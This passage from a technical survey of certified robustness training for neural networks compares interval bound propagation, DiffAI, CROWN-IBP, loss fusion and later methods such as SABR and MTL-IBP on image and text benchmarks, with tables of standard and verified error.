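Every network in the paper has a layer that correlates all neurons just before the last linear layer. In the example network, such a layer would represent h₁ as 0.8 + 0.4e₁ and h₂ as 0.3 + 0.3e₂. Subtracting the logits gives a margin of 0.5 + 0.4e₁ − 0.3e₂, which is at least −0.2. Eliding the last layer, as IBP does, gives the same bound.

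For the deepest networks, Mirman and colleagues also added DeepLoss, a loss in the middle of the network. A hidden layer has no correct label to prove, so DeepLoss penalises overlap between neurons' intervals. It can tighten the bounds early in the network even when the bounds at the output are useless.

### A language for combining losses

The loss language has basic terms for the unaltered image, a random point in the ball, an adversarial example and a box. Other terms mix two losses, shrink a region or change a number over time. In this language, IBP's recipe is

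`Mix(Point, Sub(Lin(0,1,150,10), Box), Lin(0,0.5,150,10))`

`Point` is the ordinary loss and `Box` is the interval loss. `Lin(0,1,150,10)` keeps the box at size zero for 150 epochs and then enlarges it to full size over the next ten. The last term raises the weight of the interval loss from 0 to 0.5 over the same ten epochs.

Mirman and colleagues used the language to try variations. In one, the interval loss uses a smaller box around a random point in the ball, and this box grows during training until it fills the ball. In another, an adversarial example replaces the unaltered image in the ordinary loss. Most of their best networks used both.

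### Results on CIFAR-10

All results below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, on the full test set. Mirman and colleagues verified the networks with the hybrid zonotope, except for DenseNet-100, which was so large that they used only Box.

| Network | Neurons | Standard error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional network | 230,000 | 53.8% | 72.8% |
| ResNet-Tiny, 12 layers | 312,000 | 59.8% | 76.8% |
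| ResNet-18 | 558,000 | 67.7% | 77.7% |
| SkipNet-18 | 558,000 | 71.6% | 78.8% |
| ResNet-Large | 640,000 | 61.9% | 97.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 748,000 | 64.9% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-100 | 967,000 | 63.6% | 78.1% |

ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100 were far deeper than any earlier network with certified training, and both had a verified error below the 90% of a classifier that always gives the same answer. But the smallest and shallowest network in the table had the lowest standard and verified error. The experiments show that interval training can run on a 100-layer network, but they don't show that the extra layers help. Zhang and colleagues cite a standard error of 59.8% and a verified error of 76.8% for this work, but those figures are for ResNet-Tiny, not the deep networks in the paper's abstract.

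The ordinary network that Gowal and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 misclassified 16.66% of unaltered images. ResNet-34 misclassified almost four times as many.

The abstract layers helped less than the paper's emphasis on them suggests. In one comparison on ResNet-Tiny, a few of them reduced the verified error from 82.3% to 80.4% but increased the time per epoch from 130 to 220 seconds. On SkipNet-18, they raised the verified error from 79.5% to 81.5%. ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100 used only the correlation layer at the end. Mirman and colleagues suggest that residual connections, which let a signal skip layers, made the other abstract layers unnecessary, because training can first find a shallow network that is provably robust and then bring in the remaining layers.

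Changes to the loss had a larger effect. With one loss, ResNet-Tiny with many abstract layers had a standard error of 71.1% and a verified error of 80.8%. A similar loss, which sampled the small boxes uniformly and gave the interval term a final weight of 0.35 instead of 0.5, reduced these errors to 59.8% and 76.8%.

SkipNet-18 failed to train with IBP's recipe, ending with a standard error of 89.8%. Mirman and colleagues concluded that a network this deep needs the random boxes. However, they enlarged the box over only 40 epochs, whereas Gowal and colleagues took 1,600 on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues later found that IBP can fail even on shallower networks when the box grows over too few epochs, so the short schedule may have contributed to SkipNet-18's failure.

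ResNet-Large, which had 66 million weights, took almost nine minutes per epoch to train, and Mirman and colleagues stopped it after 100 epochs. The schedule in the paper gives the interval loss zero weight until epoch 200. If the run followed that schedule, it ended before the interval loss had any effect, which would explain the verified error of 97.0%.

### Text: putting a box around allowed words

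The natural attack on text is to replace a word with a similar one or introduce a typing error, since a word can't be changed by a small amount such as 8/255 the way a pixel can. Networks represent each word or character as a vector of numbers, called its embedding, so a set of allowed replacements becomes a set of points. The interval rule can start from any box that contains those points.

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, let the attacker replace every word in a text at once, each with one of up to eight words of similar meaning. Half of the film reviews in their IMDB data set have at least 10³¹ allowed versions, so nobody could check them all. If $S_i$ is the set of words allowed at position $i$, including the original, and $\phi(w)_j$ is coordinate $j$ of the vector for word $w$, the box has the limits

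$$l_{ij} = \min_{w \in S_i} \phi(w)_j, \qquad u_{ij} = \max_{w \in S_i} \phi(w)_j.$$

Such a box can be much larger than the set of words in it. If two interchangeable words have the vectors (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box is the unit square. But if a linear layer first replaces the coordinates with their difference and their sum, the vectors become (0, 0) and (0, 2), and the box shrinks to the line between them. Jia and colleagues therefore trained a linear layer with a ReLU to transform each word vector before computing the box. Without this layer, or with the box computed before it, their convolutional network never got above 52.2% certified accuracy on a two-class task.

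They also had to write interval rules for two operations that image classifiers had not needed. LSTMs, which read a text word by word, multiply pairs of neurons. The limits of each product are the smallest and largest of the four products of the factors' limits. Attention, which weighs words against one another, uses a softmax. Its output for a word is highest when that word's score is at its upper limit and all other scores are at their lower limits.

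The next table gives errors on IMDB, where the network classifies reviews as positive or negative, and on SNLI, where it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The attack is a genetic algorithm that repeatedly changes and recombines altered texts. Data augmentation trains the network on randomly altered texts as well as the originals.

| Data set and network | Training | Error under attack | Verified error (interval) |
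|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | Ordinary | 92.1% | 99.9% |
| IMDB, convolutional | Data augmentation | 64.8% | 99.7% |
| IMDB, convolutional | IBP | 25.0% | 25.8% |
| IMDB, LSTM | IBP | 35.3% | 37.0% |
| SNLI, bag of words | Ordinary | 59.5% | 97.7% |
| SNLI, bag of words | Data augmentation | 31.5% | 92.3% |
| SNLI, bag of words | IBP | 25.0% | 27.3% |

For the IMDB convolutional network, the true worst-case error lies in a range less than one point wide. Checking 1,000 reviews took five seconds with the interval bound and more than three hours with the attack. The LSTM did worse, possibly because its bounds pass through one step per word and loosen along the way.

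Standard error increased much less than on CIFAR-10. It rose from 11% to 19% for the IMDB convolutional network and from 17% to 21% for the SNLI bag-of-words network, which ignores word order. The IMDB network also misclassified 14% of its training reviews, and making it deeper or wider did not help. Lack of capacity therefore does not seem to have been the problem here, although Gowal and colleagues had recommended larger networks because IBP limits capacity.

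The training schedule mattered less too. When Jia and colleagues used the full-sized box from the start, certified accuracy dropped by five points. On MNIST at 0.4, by contrast, no network had trained without a gradual increase in box size. Keeping the weight of the ordinary loss, κ, fixed did no harm and may have helped, which is some evidence against the need to lower it gradually.

A simpler defence would be to give all interchangeable words the same vector. Jia and colleagues found that this would merge 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary into one group, because chains of similar words connect "good" to "bad" and "excellent" to "terrible".

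### Text: a limited number of changes

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, allowed the attacker up to δ changes per text. A box fits this attack poorly because it also contains every version in which all the symbols have changed.

They used a simplex instead, a shape whose corners are the original text and one further point for each possible single change. With a budget of one, the corners are simply the texts with one change. For a larger budget, each corner moves δ times as far from the original $x_0$. If $d_1, \dots, d_\delta$ are the effects of changes at different positions, then

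$$x_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\delta} d_k \;=\; \frac{1}{\delta}\sum_{k=1}^{\delta}\,(x_0 + \delta\, d_k),$$

so a text with δ changes is the average of δ corners and lies inside the simplex. The number of corners does not grow with the budget. One sentence in their data has 206 possible versions with one typing error and about 1.4 million with up to three, but the simplex for either budget has only about 200 corners.

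A linear function over a simplex reaches its minimum and maximum at corners, so Huang and colleagues pass every corner through the first layer and take the smallest and largest result for each neuron. From the second layer on, they use the ordinary interval rule. The drawback of the larger budget is that the simplex also contains points where one symbol has moved δ times as far as any real replacement would move it.

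The text experiments used sentences from film reviews (SST) with up to three changes and news articles (AG News) with up to two. With so few changes, it was still possible to check every allowed version, so the last column gives the exact worst-case error. The image experiments could only give upper and lower bounds on this error.

| Task | Training | Standard error | Error under attack | Exact worst-case error |
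|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, typing errors | Ordinary | 20.2% | 63.5% | 89.7% |
| SST, typing errors | Adversarial | 21.0% | 25.1% | 74.2% |
| SST, typing errors | IBP | 25.8% | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| SST, synonyms | Ordinary | 15.2% | 28.7% | 30.2% |
| SST, synonyms | Adversarial | 15.0% | 23.2% | 25.4% |
| SST, synonyms | IBP | 18.3% | 22.8% | 23.5% |
| AG News, typing errors | Ordinary | 10.5% | 24.6% | 34.9% |
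| AG News, typing errors | Adversarial | 9.5% | 14.5% | 18.4% |
| AG News, typing errors | IBP | 12.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% |

For typing errors on SST, the adversarially trained network looks slightly more robust under attack than the IBP network, but its true error is almost three times as high. This is a clear case of the risk Raghunathan and colleagues had described. With synonyms, where the attacker has far fewer options, IBP's advantage is only 1.9 points, or about 35 of the 1,821 test sentences. Its error on unmodified sentences is also 3.3 points higher than with adversarial training.

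These networks had a single convolutional layer, and Huang and colleagues expected the bounds to loosen in deeper ones. Word vectors that place synonyms closer together make the simplex smaller, so the interval bound could verify more sentences, even for networks with ordinary training.

### Transformers and auto_LiRPA

Unlike either group, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, used their library auto_LiRPA to certify a Transformer, the attention-based design then replacing LSTMs. CROWN-IBP's original program handled only networks whose layers form a simple chain. The new library treats any PyTorch network as a graph of operations. It has a rule for bounding each type of operation by linear functions, and it passes the bounds backwards through the graph, much as automatic differentiation passes gradients.

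For text, a linear bound is a sum with one term per word. A short dynamic program finds the replacements within the budget that lower this sum the most. On SST with up to six synonyms replaced, the averages over five runs were these:

| Network | Training | Standard error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | IBP | 20.2% | 23.8% |
| LSTM | Intervals and linear bound | 20.6% | 23.4% |
| Transformer | IBP | 21.6% | 23.4% |
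| Transformer | Intervals and linear bound | 21.5% | 22.6% |

With ordinary training, the standard error was 15.1% for the LSTM and 18.0% for the Transformer. Certified training raised it by between three and six points. The linear bound lowered the Transformer's verified error by 0.8 points, which is more than the variation between runs. For the LSTM, the difference is well within that variation.

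Soon afterwards, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) used a different kind of certificate in *SAFER*. Their method replaces words at random many times and derives a statistical guarantee from the model's predictions. It needs no bounds on individual neurons and works on much larger pre-trained language models such as BERT. On IMDB, they report significantly better certified results than earlier methods.

### Loss fusion

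CROWN-IBP's backward pass carries one row of coefficients for each wrong class. Xu and colleagues removed this dependence with loss fusion, which bounds the loss directly instead of bounding every margin first. Cross-entropy is the logarithm of

$$S = 1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-m_j},$$

where $m_j$ is the margin over class $j$. The interval pass gives a lower and an upper limit for each margin. Between those limits, the curve $e^{-m_j}$ lies below the straight line that joins its two ends, so replacing every curve with its line gives an upper bound on S. The sum of these lines is a single linear function of the last hidden layer, and the backward pass has to carry only one row, however many classes there are. The logarithm of the result is an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

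In the example network, the interval limits on the margin m are −0.2 and 1.2. The straight line between the ends of the curve is about 1.09 − 0.66m, so S is at most about 2.09 − 0.66m. CROWN-IBP's linear bound shows that m is at least 0.10, so S is at most about 2.02 and the loss at most 0.71. The upper bound on the loss is 0.80 with the interval bound alone and 0.64 with the linear bound without loss fusion, while the true worst case is 0.60. Loss fusion is looser than the separate linear bound here because its straight line depends on the wide interval limits.

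Loss fusion also has an advantage when there are many classes, because its single linear function of the pixels has one worst perturbation instead of a different one for each class. Xu and colleagues prove that the fused bound is at least as tight as the unfused one if both approaches start from the same limits on the margins. They call the bound on S a lower bound in the theorem, but proving robustness requires an upper bound.

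Loss fusion saved time and memory even with ten classes. For ResNeXt, a type of residual network, one epoch on CIFAR-10 took 15 seconds with ordinary training, 32 with IBP, 133 with the linear bound and 56 with loss fusion. Loss fusion also cut memory use from 44 GB to 19 GB. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, none of the four networks in the comparison fitted in memory without loss fusion. With it, training took about three to five times as long as ordinary training.

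### Tiny-ImageNet and downscaled ImageNet

Xu and colleagues trained four architectures on Tiny-ImageNet at a radius of 1/255, with IBP and with loss fusion:

| Network | IBP, standard | IBP, verified | Loss fusion, standard | Loss fusion, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer convolutional | 78.54% | 87.96% | 78.42% | 87.31% |
| DenseNet | 78.40% | 86.87% | 77.96% | 85.44% |
| WideResNet | 73.54% | 85.15% | 72.18% | 84.14% |
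| ResNeXt | 78.94% | 87.70% | 78.58% | 86.95% |

Loss fusion had lower verified error than IBP each time, but only by 0.65 to 1.43 points. Their errors under PGD differed by less than 0.4 points, and IBP's were slightly lower for DenseNet and WideResNet, so the gain may come largely from easier verification. Changing the architecture helped more. With IBP alone, WideResNet's verified error was 2.81 points below the convolutional network's.

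On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the order was reversed. With loss fusion, the seven-layer convolutional network had the lowest verified error, 66.62%, only 0.32 points below CROWN-IBP's 66.94%. The three more complex architectures had between 67.57% and 68.25%. As in the DiffAI experiments, more complex networks could be trained but did not do better on this data set.

Xu and colleagues used loss fusion to train a WideResNet on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels and a perturbation radius of 1/255. The network had a standard error of 83.77%, a PGD error of 89.74% and a verified error of 91.27%, which is 2.60 points lower than the verified error of Gowal and colleagues' IBP network. But the two networks have different architectures, and on Tiny-ImageNet changing only the architecture made a difference of that size.

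Loss fusion made the linear bound practical for 1,000 classes, but at a radius of one brightness step the network still misclassified about five out of six unaltered images. This standard error was barely better than IBP's 84.04%, while the ordinary network that Gowal and colleagues trained on the same images had an error of 48.84%.

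## How the three methods compare under equal conditions

The papers on DiffAI, IBP and CROWN-IBP compared methods that differed in network, training length and verifier as well as in the bound, so their rankings have several causes. When two later groups retrained IBP and CROWN-IBP with the same settings, most of CROWN-IBP's published lead disappeared, and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 the order reversed.

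### The three methods side by side

| | DiffAI | IBP | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound used in training | Box, with the hybrid zonotope as a slower option | Interval, with elision of the last layer | Interval for hidden neurons, a mixture of interval and linear bounds for margins |
| Bound used for verification | Mostly zonotopes | Time-limited MIP solver, or interval on ImageNet | Interval, or linear on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 |
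| Robust loss | Softplus of the lowest margin bound, weighted by 0.1 | Cross-entropy on worst-case logits | Cross-entropy on the mixed margin bounds |
| Schedule | Fixed weights in 2018, ramps in the 2019 extension | ε rises from 0 while κ falls from 1 | As IBP, with β usually falling from 1 to 0 |
| Cost | About 3 times ordinary training with Box | A little over twice ordinary training | 1.5 to 3.5 times IBP |
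| Largest network | ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100 (2019) | WideResNet, 1.8 million hidden units | Large convolutional network, 230,000 hidden units |

All three methods train on a sound, differentiable upper bound on a worst-case loss, and most runs mix this bound with the ordinary loss. CROWN-IBP is the same as IBP when β = 0, and IBP is the same as DiffAI with Box when it is run without elision and with DiffAI's loss and fixed loss weights.

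The three methods differ mainly in how they deal with loose bounds. DiffAI uses a more precise domain for verification, IBP uses a different loss and schedule, and CROWN-IBP uses a tighter bound early in training.

### Who introduced what

Training on interval bounds predates the paper by Gowal and colleagues that named IBP. DiffAI already included it as the Box domain, and Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that DiffAI and the work of Dvijotham and colleagues had studied the core approach "to some extent". They list their own contributions as a different loss function, elision of the last layer, the training curriculum and the results.

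Later papers divide the credit similarly. According to Zhang and colleagues, the Box domain is what Gowal and colleagues call IBP, and the IBP paper improved on it with a more precise treatment of the last layer and better training schemes. Gowal and Stanforth co-wrote that account, so it partly reflects the views of IBP's own developers. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) credit Mirman and colleagues with being the first to train a certifiably robust network with interval bounds, and Gowal and colleagues with making the approach more effective.

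"First" is a slight simplification, because Dvijotham and colleagues also trained networks on interval bounds in 2018, though only as a baseline.

Some later papers describe DiffAI as a zonotope method and so contrast it with IBP. That description fits DiffAI's more precise domains but not Box, which it used for most of its training. Gowal and colleagues claim both the ε schedule and elision as contributions, but the schedule mattered far more in their ablation.

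### The same short schedule for both methods

Shi and colleagues wanted to shorten certified training, which by then took thousands of epochs on CIFAR-10. They trained IBP and CROWN-IBP as baselines on the same networks with the same schedules of 70 or 160 epochs, and repeated each run three to five times. Their CROWN-IBP used loss fusion, a variant by Xu and colleagues that takes less compute, and switched to the interval bound alone once ε reached its full value. They verified the networks with the interval bound alone too.

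The table gives mean errors on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 after 160 epochs, for a seven-layer convolutional network (CNN7) and two residual networks.

| Network | IBP, standard | IBP, verified | CROWN-IBP, standard | CROWN-IBP, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN7 | 53.80% | 67.01% | 58.76% | 69.67% |
| WideResNet | 54.31% | 67.45% | 60.39% | 70.07% |
| ResNeXt | 55.23% | 68.28% | 61.08% | 71.26% |

IBP had the lower error in every column, and the gap was much larger than the variation between runs. On MNIST at 0.4, the two methods nearly tied, at 12.03% and 12.04%, and on Tiny-ImageNet, which method did better depended on the network and the schedule. Huan Zhang, who led the work on CROWN-IBP, is a co-author of this paper, so the results are unlikely to be due to a reimplementation that was unfair to CROWN-IBP.

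Shi and colleagues think CROWN-IBP with loss fusion needs a longer schedule, and its published verified error of 66.62% after 2,000 epochs supports them. But on CNN7, IBP's lead over CROWN-IBP was 1.41 points with a 70-epoch schedule and 2.66 with a 160-epoch one, so any advantage CROWN-IBP gains from more training must require a schedule longer than 160 epochs.

Plain IBP performed well largely because of batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's input to a stable mean and variance across the images in a batch. Earlier certified networks used it in only some layers or not at all. Without it, IBP's verified error on CNN7 was 69.43%. Adding it to the convolutional layers reduced the error only to 69.21%, but adding it to the hidden fully connected layer as well reduced it to 67.01%, practically the same as the 66.94% that the original CROWN-IBP reached after 3,200 epochs.

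According to Shi and colleagues, batch normalisation helps because IBP tends to make neurons inactive. A ReLU whose input is always negative has an output interval of width zero, so switching neurons off easily tightens the bounds, but it wastes capacity. Batch normalisation moves the centres of the intervals back toward zero, which keeps more neurons active.

They also dealt directly with the explosion of the bounds at the start of training. If Δ is the width of the interval at a neuron's input and a layer has $n$ inputs with random weights $W$, the average width grows from one layer to the next by the factor

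$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta_i]}{\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{i-1}]} = \frac{n_i}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|W_i|.$$

The division by two accounts for the ReLU, which removes half of the interval's width on average at initialisation. With the common Xavier initialisation, the factor is √n/4, or about 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. Shi and colleagues instead draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the factor exactly 1.

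With this initialisation alone, the verified error rose slightly to 67.63%. Adding two penalties during the ramp, one on wide intervals and one on an imbalance between active and inactive neurons, lowered the error to 65.58%. The full recipe took about 2.6 hours on one GPU, compared with about 14.5 hours on four GPUs for the 2,000-epoch CROWN-IBP run.

Zhang and colleagues explained CROWN-IBP's success by arguing that loose bounds early in training do lasting harm. The gains from better initialisation and penalties on wide intervals support that explanation. But these techniques also make the linear bound less necessary, because they can keep the intervals narrow without it.

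### The CTBENCH comparison

The broadest controlled comparison is *CTBENCH*, a shared code library and benchmark by Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) that appeared at ICML 2025. They wrote it because papers on certified training usually copied earlier results instead of rerunning the methods, even when the verifier or its time limit had changed. They also considered the baselines badly tuned.

Mao and colleagues trained every method on CNN7 with batch normalisation in all layers but the last. All the certified methods used the initialisation and penalties from Shi and colleagues. Training took 160 epochs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 240 at 8/255. Mao and colleagues tuned settings for each method, such as a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. They also corrected batch normalisation errors in earlier programs. In some of those programs, the normalisation statistics changed between parts of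 the loss within a single training step.

The comparison used the same verification procedure for every network. MN-BAB, a complete verifier, spent up to 1,000 seconds on each image that the interval and CROWN-IBP bounds could not prove robust. It uses branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases for the two states of an unstable ReLU until it can settle each case.

Their "IBP" is therefore the improved version from 2021, and their "CROWN-IBP" is the version with loss fusion. They did not retrain DiffAI with its own loss or zonotopes. They cite the DiffAI and IBP papers together as the origin of IBP.

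The next table gives mean verified errors over three runs. The last two columns show how many points lower CROWN-IBP's error was than IBP's, first in CTBENCH and then in the papers that introduced CROWN-IBP and loss fusion. A negative number means IBP did better.

| Data set and radius | IBP | CROWN-IBP | CROWN-IBP's lead in CTBENCH | Lead as first published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.75% | 1.83% | −0.08 | 0.51 |
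| MNIST, 0.3 | 6.18% | 6.16% | 0.02 | 1.45 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 44.68% | 43.31% | 1.37 | 9.16 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 65.01% | 67.51% | −2.50 | 3.87 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 80.13% | 78.31% | 1.82 | 0.65 |

The difference on MNIST disappears. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, about a seventh of the published lead remains, and even that is uncertain because the standard deviation between runs is about 0.6 points. At 8/255, IBP's lead is many times the variation between runs, while the two methods' error rates on unperturbed images are almost equal, at 51.26% for IBP and 51.76% for CROWN-IBP. CROWN-IBP's advantage on Tiny-ImageNet is larger than before.

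Attacks on the networks from the main run show that better verification could not change either CIFAR-10 ranking for those networks. At 2/255, attacks succeeded against the IBP network on 43.90% of the images, more than the CROWN-IBP network's verified error of 42.89%. At 8/255, they succeeded against the CROWN-IBP network on 67.23%, more than the IBP network's verified error of 64.72%.

A weaker verifier could. These are the verified errors of the two networks at 2/255 under three verifiers:

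| Training | Interval bound | CROWN-IBP bound | MN-BAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 45.78% | 45.43% | 44.01% |
| CROWN-IBP | 50.08% | 45.14% | 42.89% |

If we used the interval bound to evaluate both networks, CROWN-IBP would score more than four points worse than IBP, even though its network is more robust.

### How far the new ranking can be trusted

Most of the change at 2/255 came from a better IBP baseline. IBP's verified error fell by about 10.5 points from the value that Zhang and colleagues had obtained, while CROWN-IBP's fell by only 2.7. At 8/255, IBP improved by 5.8 points, but CROWN-IBP got slightly worse, from 66.94% to 67.51%, despite the stronger verifier and extra tuning. Something in the new version must have made it worse. The shorter schedule and loss fusion are the obvious candidates, but neither group trained the original CROWN-IBP for comparison. The results show that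 IBP is the better choice at this radius for short training, but not whether it would still be better after 3,200 epochs.

The original network at 2/255 also had a standard error of 28.48%, about four points lower than the retrained network's. Mao and colleagues chose their settings for verified accuracy and treated any gain in standard accuracy as a bonus, so a user who cares about both might prefer the original network.

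Mao and colleagues also appear to have chosen settings using the same images for which they report results, as is common in this literature. This makes all the errors look a little too low and favors methods with more settings to tune. IBP has the fewest, so the comparison is probably biased against it.

CTBENCH shows the importance of tuning in a separate test of IBP on MNIST at 0.3. The published verified error was 6.90%. The same settings gave 6.82% in CTBENCH's code, and tuning reduced that to 6.20%. The best newer method's published lead over IBP in this setting was 0.52 points, less than the 0.62 points IBP gained from tuning. In CTBENCH's main results, the lead was 0.15 points.

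The history of interval training at 8/255 tells the same story over a longer period. Every network below trained on the interval bound without a linear bound or an attack:

| Recipe | Epochs | Verified error |
|---|---|---|
| IBP paper, corrected for the extra PGD loss | 3,200 | 73.52% |
| Retrained for the CROWN-IBP paper, κ falling to 0 | 3,200 | 70.81% |
| CNN7 with batch normalisation in every layer | 160 | 67.01% |
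| The same with new initialisation and penalties | 160 | 65.58% |
| CTBENCH, with tuning and a complete verifier | 240 | 65.01% |

The error fell by 8.5 points while the bound used in training stayed the same. This drop is larger than any difference between IBP and CROWN-IBP at this radius, and it supports Gowal and colleagues' original argument that how a network is trained matters more than how tight the bound is.

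One part of their recipe, keeping half of the weight on the ordinary loss at the end of training, did not hold up as well. In CTBENCH, IBP and CROWN-IBP had their lowest verified errors on all five benchmarks with no weight on the ordinary loss, although Mao and colleagues tried weights only up to 0.3, below the recommended 0.5.

The evidence for DiffAI is indirect. IBP is based on its Box domain, and Mao and colleagues conclude that the box is still the most effective approximation for training, although it is the least precise. Training with zonotopes has not done as well. A 2020 method by Balunović and Vechev trains one layer at a time and, according to Mao and colleagues, uses the DeepZ zonotope. Shi and colleagues list its verified error as 72.5% at 8/255, though its standard error was 48.3%, lower than that of any IBP or CROWN-IBP network in the 2021 comparison.

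### Newer methods built on the interval bound

The lowest verified errors in CTBENCH come from methods that combine interval bounds with adversarial attacks. SABR, introduced by Müller and colleagues in 2023, first uses PGD to find a damaging input. It then applies the interval rule to a small box around that input, inside the full ball, with a radius of λε. MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues published in 2024, takes a weighted average of two losses:

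$$L = (1-\tau)\,L_{\text{PGD}} + \tau\,L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

STAPS starts from SABR's small box but applies the interval rule only to the first part of the network and uses PGD for the rest.

None of these losses is guaranteed to upper-bound the worst-case loss, so the methods no longer strictly fit the definition of certified training. The robustness guarantee comes entirely from the verifier that checks the trained network.

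The example network shows how they reduce IBP's pessimism. The true worst-case margin is 0.2 (loss 0.60), which PGD finds at x = (0.5, 0.1). The elided interval bound over the full ball is −0.2 (loss 0.80). The rows use the values of λ and τ that worked best on CIFAR-10, the smaller at 2/255 and the larger at 8/255.

| Training loss | Margin bound | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| SABR, λ = 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
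| SABR, λ = 0.7 | −0.08 | 0.73 |
| MTL-IBP, τ = 0.01 | 0.2 and −0.2, averaged as losses | 0.60 |
| MTL-IBP, τ = 0.5 | 0.2 and −0.2, averaged as losses | 0.70 |

At the small radius, both methods are close to adversarial training, with just enough of the interval loss to make verification possible. At the large radius they move most or half of the way back to IBP. Their mean errors over three runs on CIFAR-10 reflect this:

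| Method | 2/255, standard | 2/255, verified | 8/255, standard | 8/255, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 33.15% | 44.68% | 51.26% | 65.01% |
| SABR | 22.18% | 36.38% | 47.49% | 65.03% |
| STAPS | 23.12% | 36.04% | 48.54% | 64.68% |
| MTL-IBP | 21.09% | 36.00% | 46.28% | 64.77% |

At 2/255, the newer methods lower the verified error by more than eight points and the standard error by ten to twelve. At 8/255, their verified errors differ from IBP's by no more than the variation between runs, but their standard errors are three to five points lower.

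The methods also succeed on many of the same images. Mao and colleagues counted how many of six certified networks, one per method tested, could be verified on each CIFAR-10 test image. At 8/255, all six could be verified on 2,268 images and none on 5,206. If the networks had failed independently, all six would have been verified on only 18 images and none on 766. The choice of method therefore affects about a quarter of the test set, and most of the remaining error comes from images on which none of the six could be verified.

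These methods keep the interval rule, the gradual increase of ε and, in some settings, a training radius larger than the test radius. SABR and STAPS, for example, used a training radius of 3/255 for the test at 2/255. The original IBP result at 8/255 came from an unpublished version that added a PGD loss, and MTL-IBP resembles that version. Bunel, Dvijotham and Stanforth co-wrote both the IBP and MTL-IBP papers.

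At small radii, these methods no longer aim for a tight interval bound. For the MTL-IBP network at 2/255, the interval bound proved 62 of the 10,000 test images robust and the CROWN-IBP bound 2,331, while MN-BAB proved 6,441. Gowal and colleagues had attributed IBP's success to a tight interval bound, but here the interval loss is useful in training even though the bound proves almost no images robust afterwards. DiffAI had already trained with a bound that was quick to compute and certified with a more precise one, and these methods take that approach much further.

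MTL-IBP's drawback is longer verification. On one GPU, the IBP network at 2/255 took about 3 hours to train and 36 to verify, while the MTL-IBP network took 10 hours to train and 75 to verify. More of the MTL-IBP network's neurons are unstable, so branch and bound has to consider more cases.

Faster implementations may reduce these computational demands. In *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) generate a verifier program specialised to each network architecture. They used this approach to run DeepPoly, an analysis based on linear bounds, on a network with 13.6 million neurons. The largest network that any earlier implementation they tested could handle had about 968,000. The first experiments with the verifier DeepZ used networks trained with a system based on DiffAI.

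Researchers still disagree about why the loosest bound trains the best networks. Zhang and colleagues conjectured that linear bounds over-regularise the weights. Mao and colleagues cite two other explanations, both about how the loss varies with the weights. Lee and colleagues (2021) attribute the poor results of tighter bounds to a loss that is not smooth, and Jovanović and colleagues (2022) to one that is discontinuous or overly sensitive to small changes in the weights. One such discontinuity occurs in CROWN's lower line, whose slope jumps between 0 and 1. The interval rule has no such jumps. These explanations could all be partly right. Later attempts to smooth the loss of tighter bounds have not yet replaced interval bounds.
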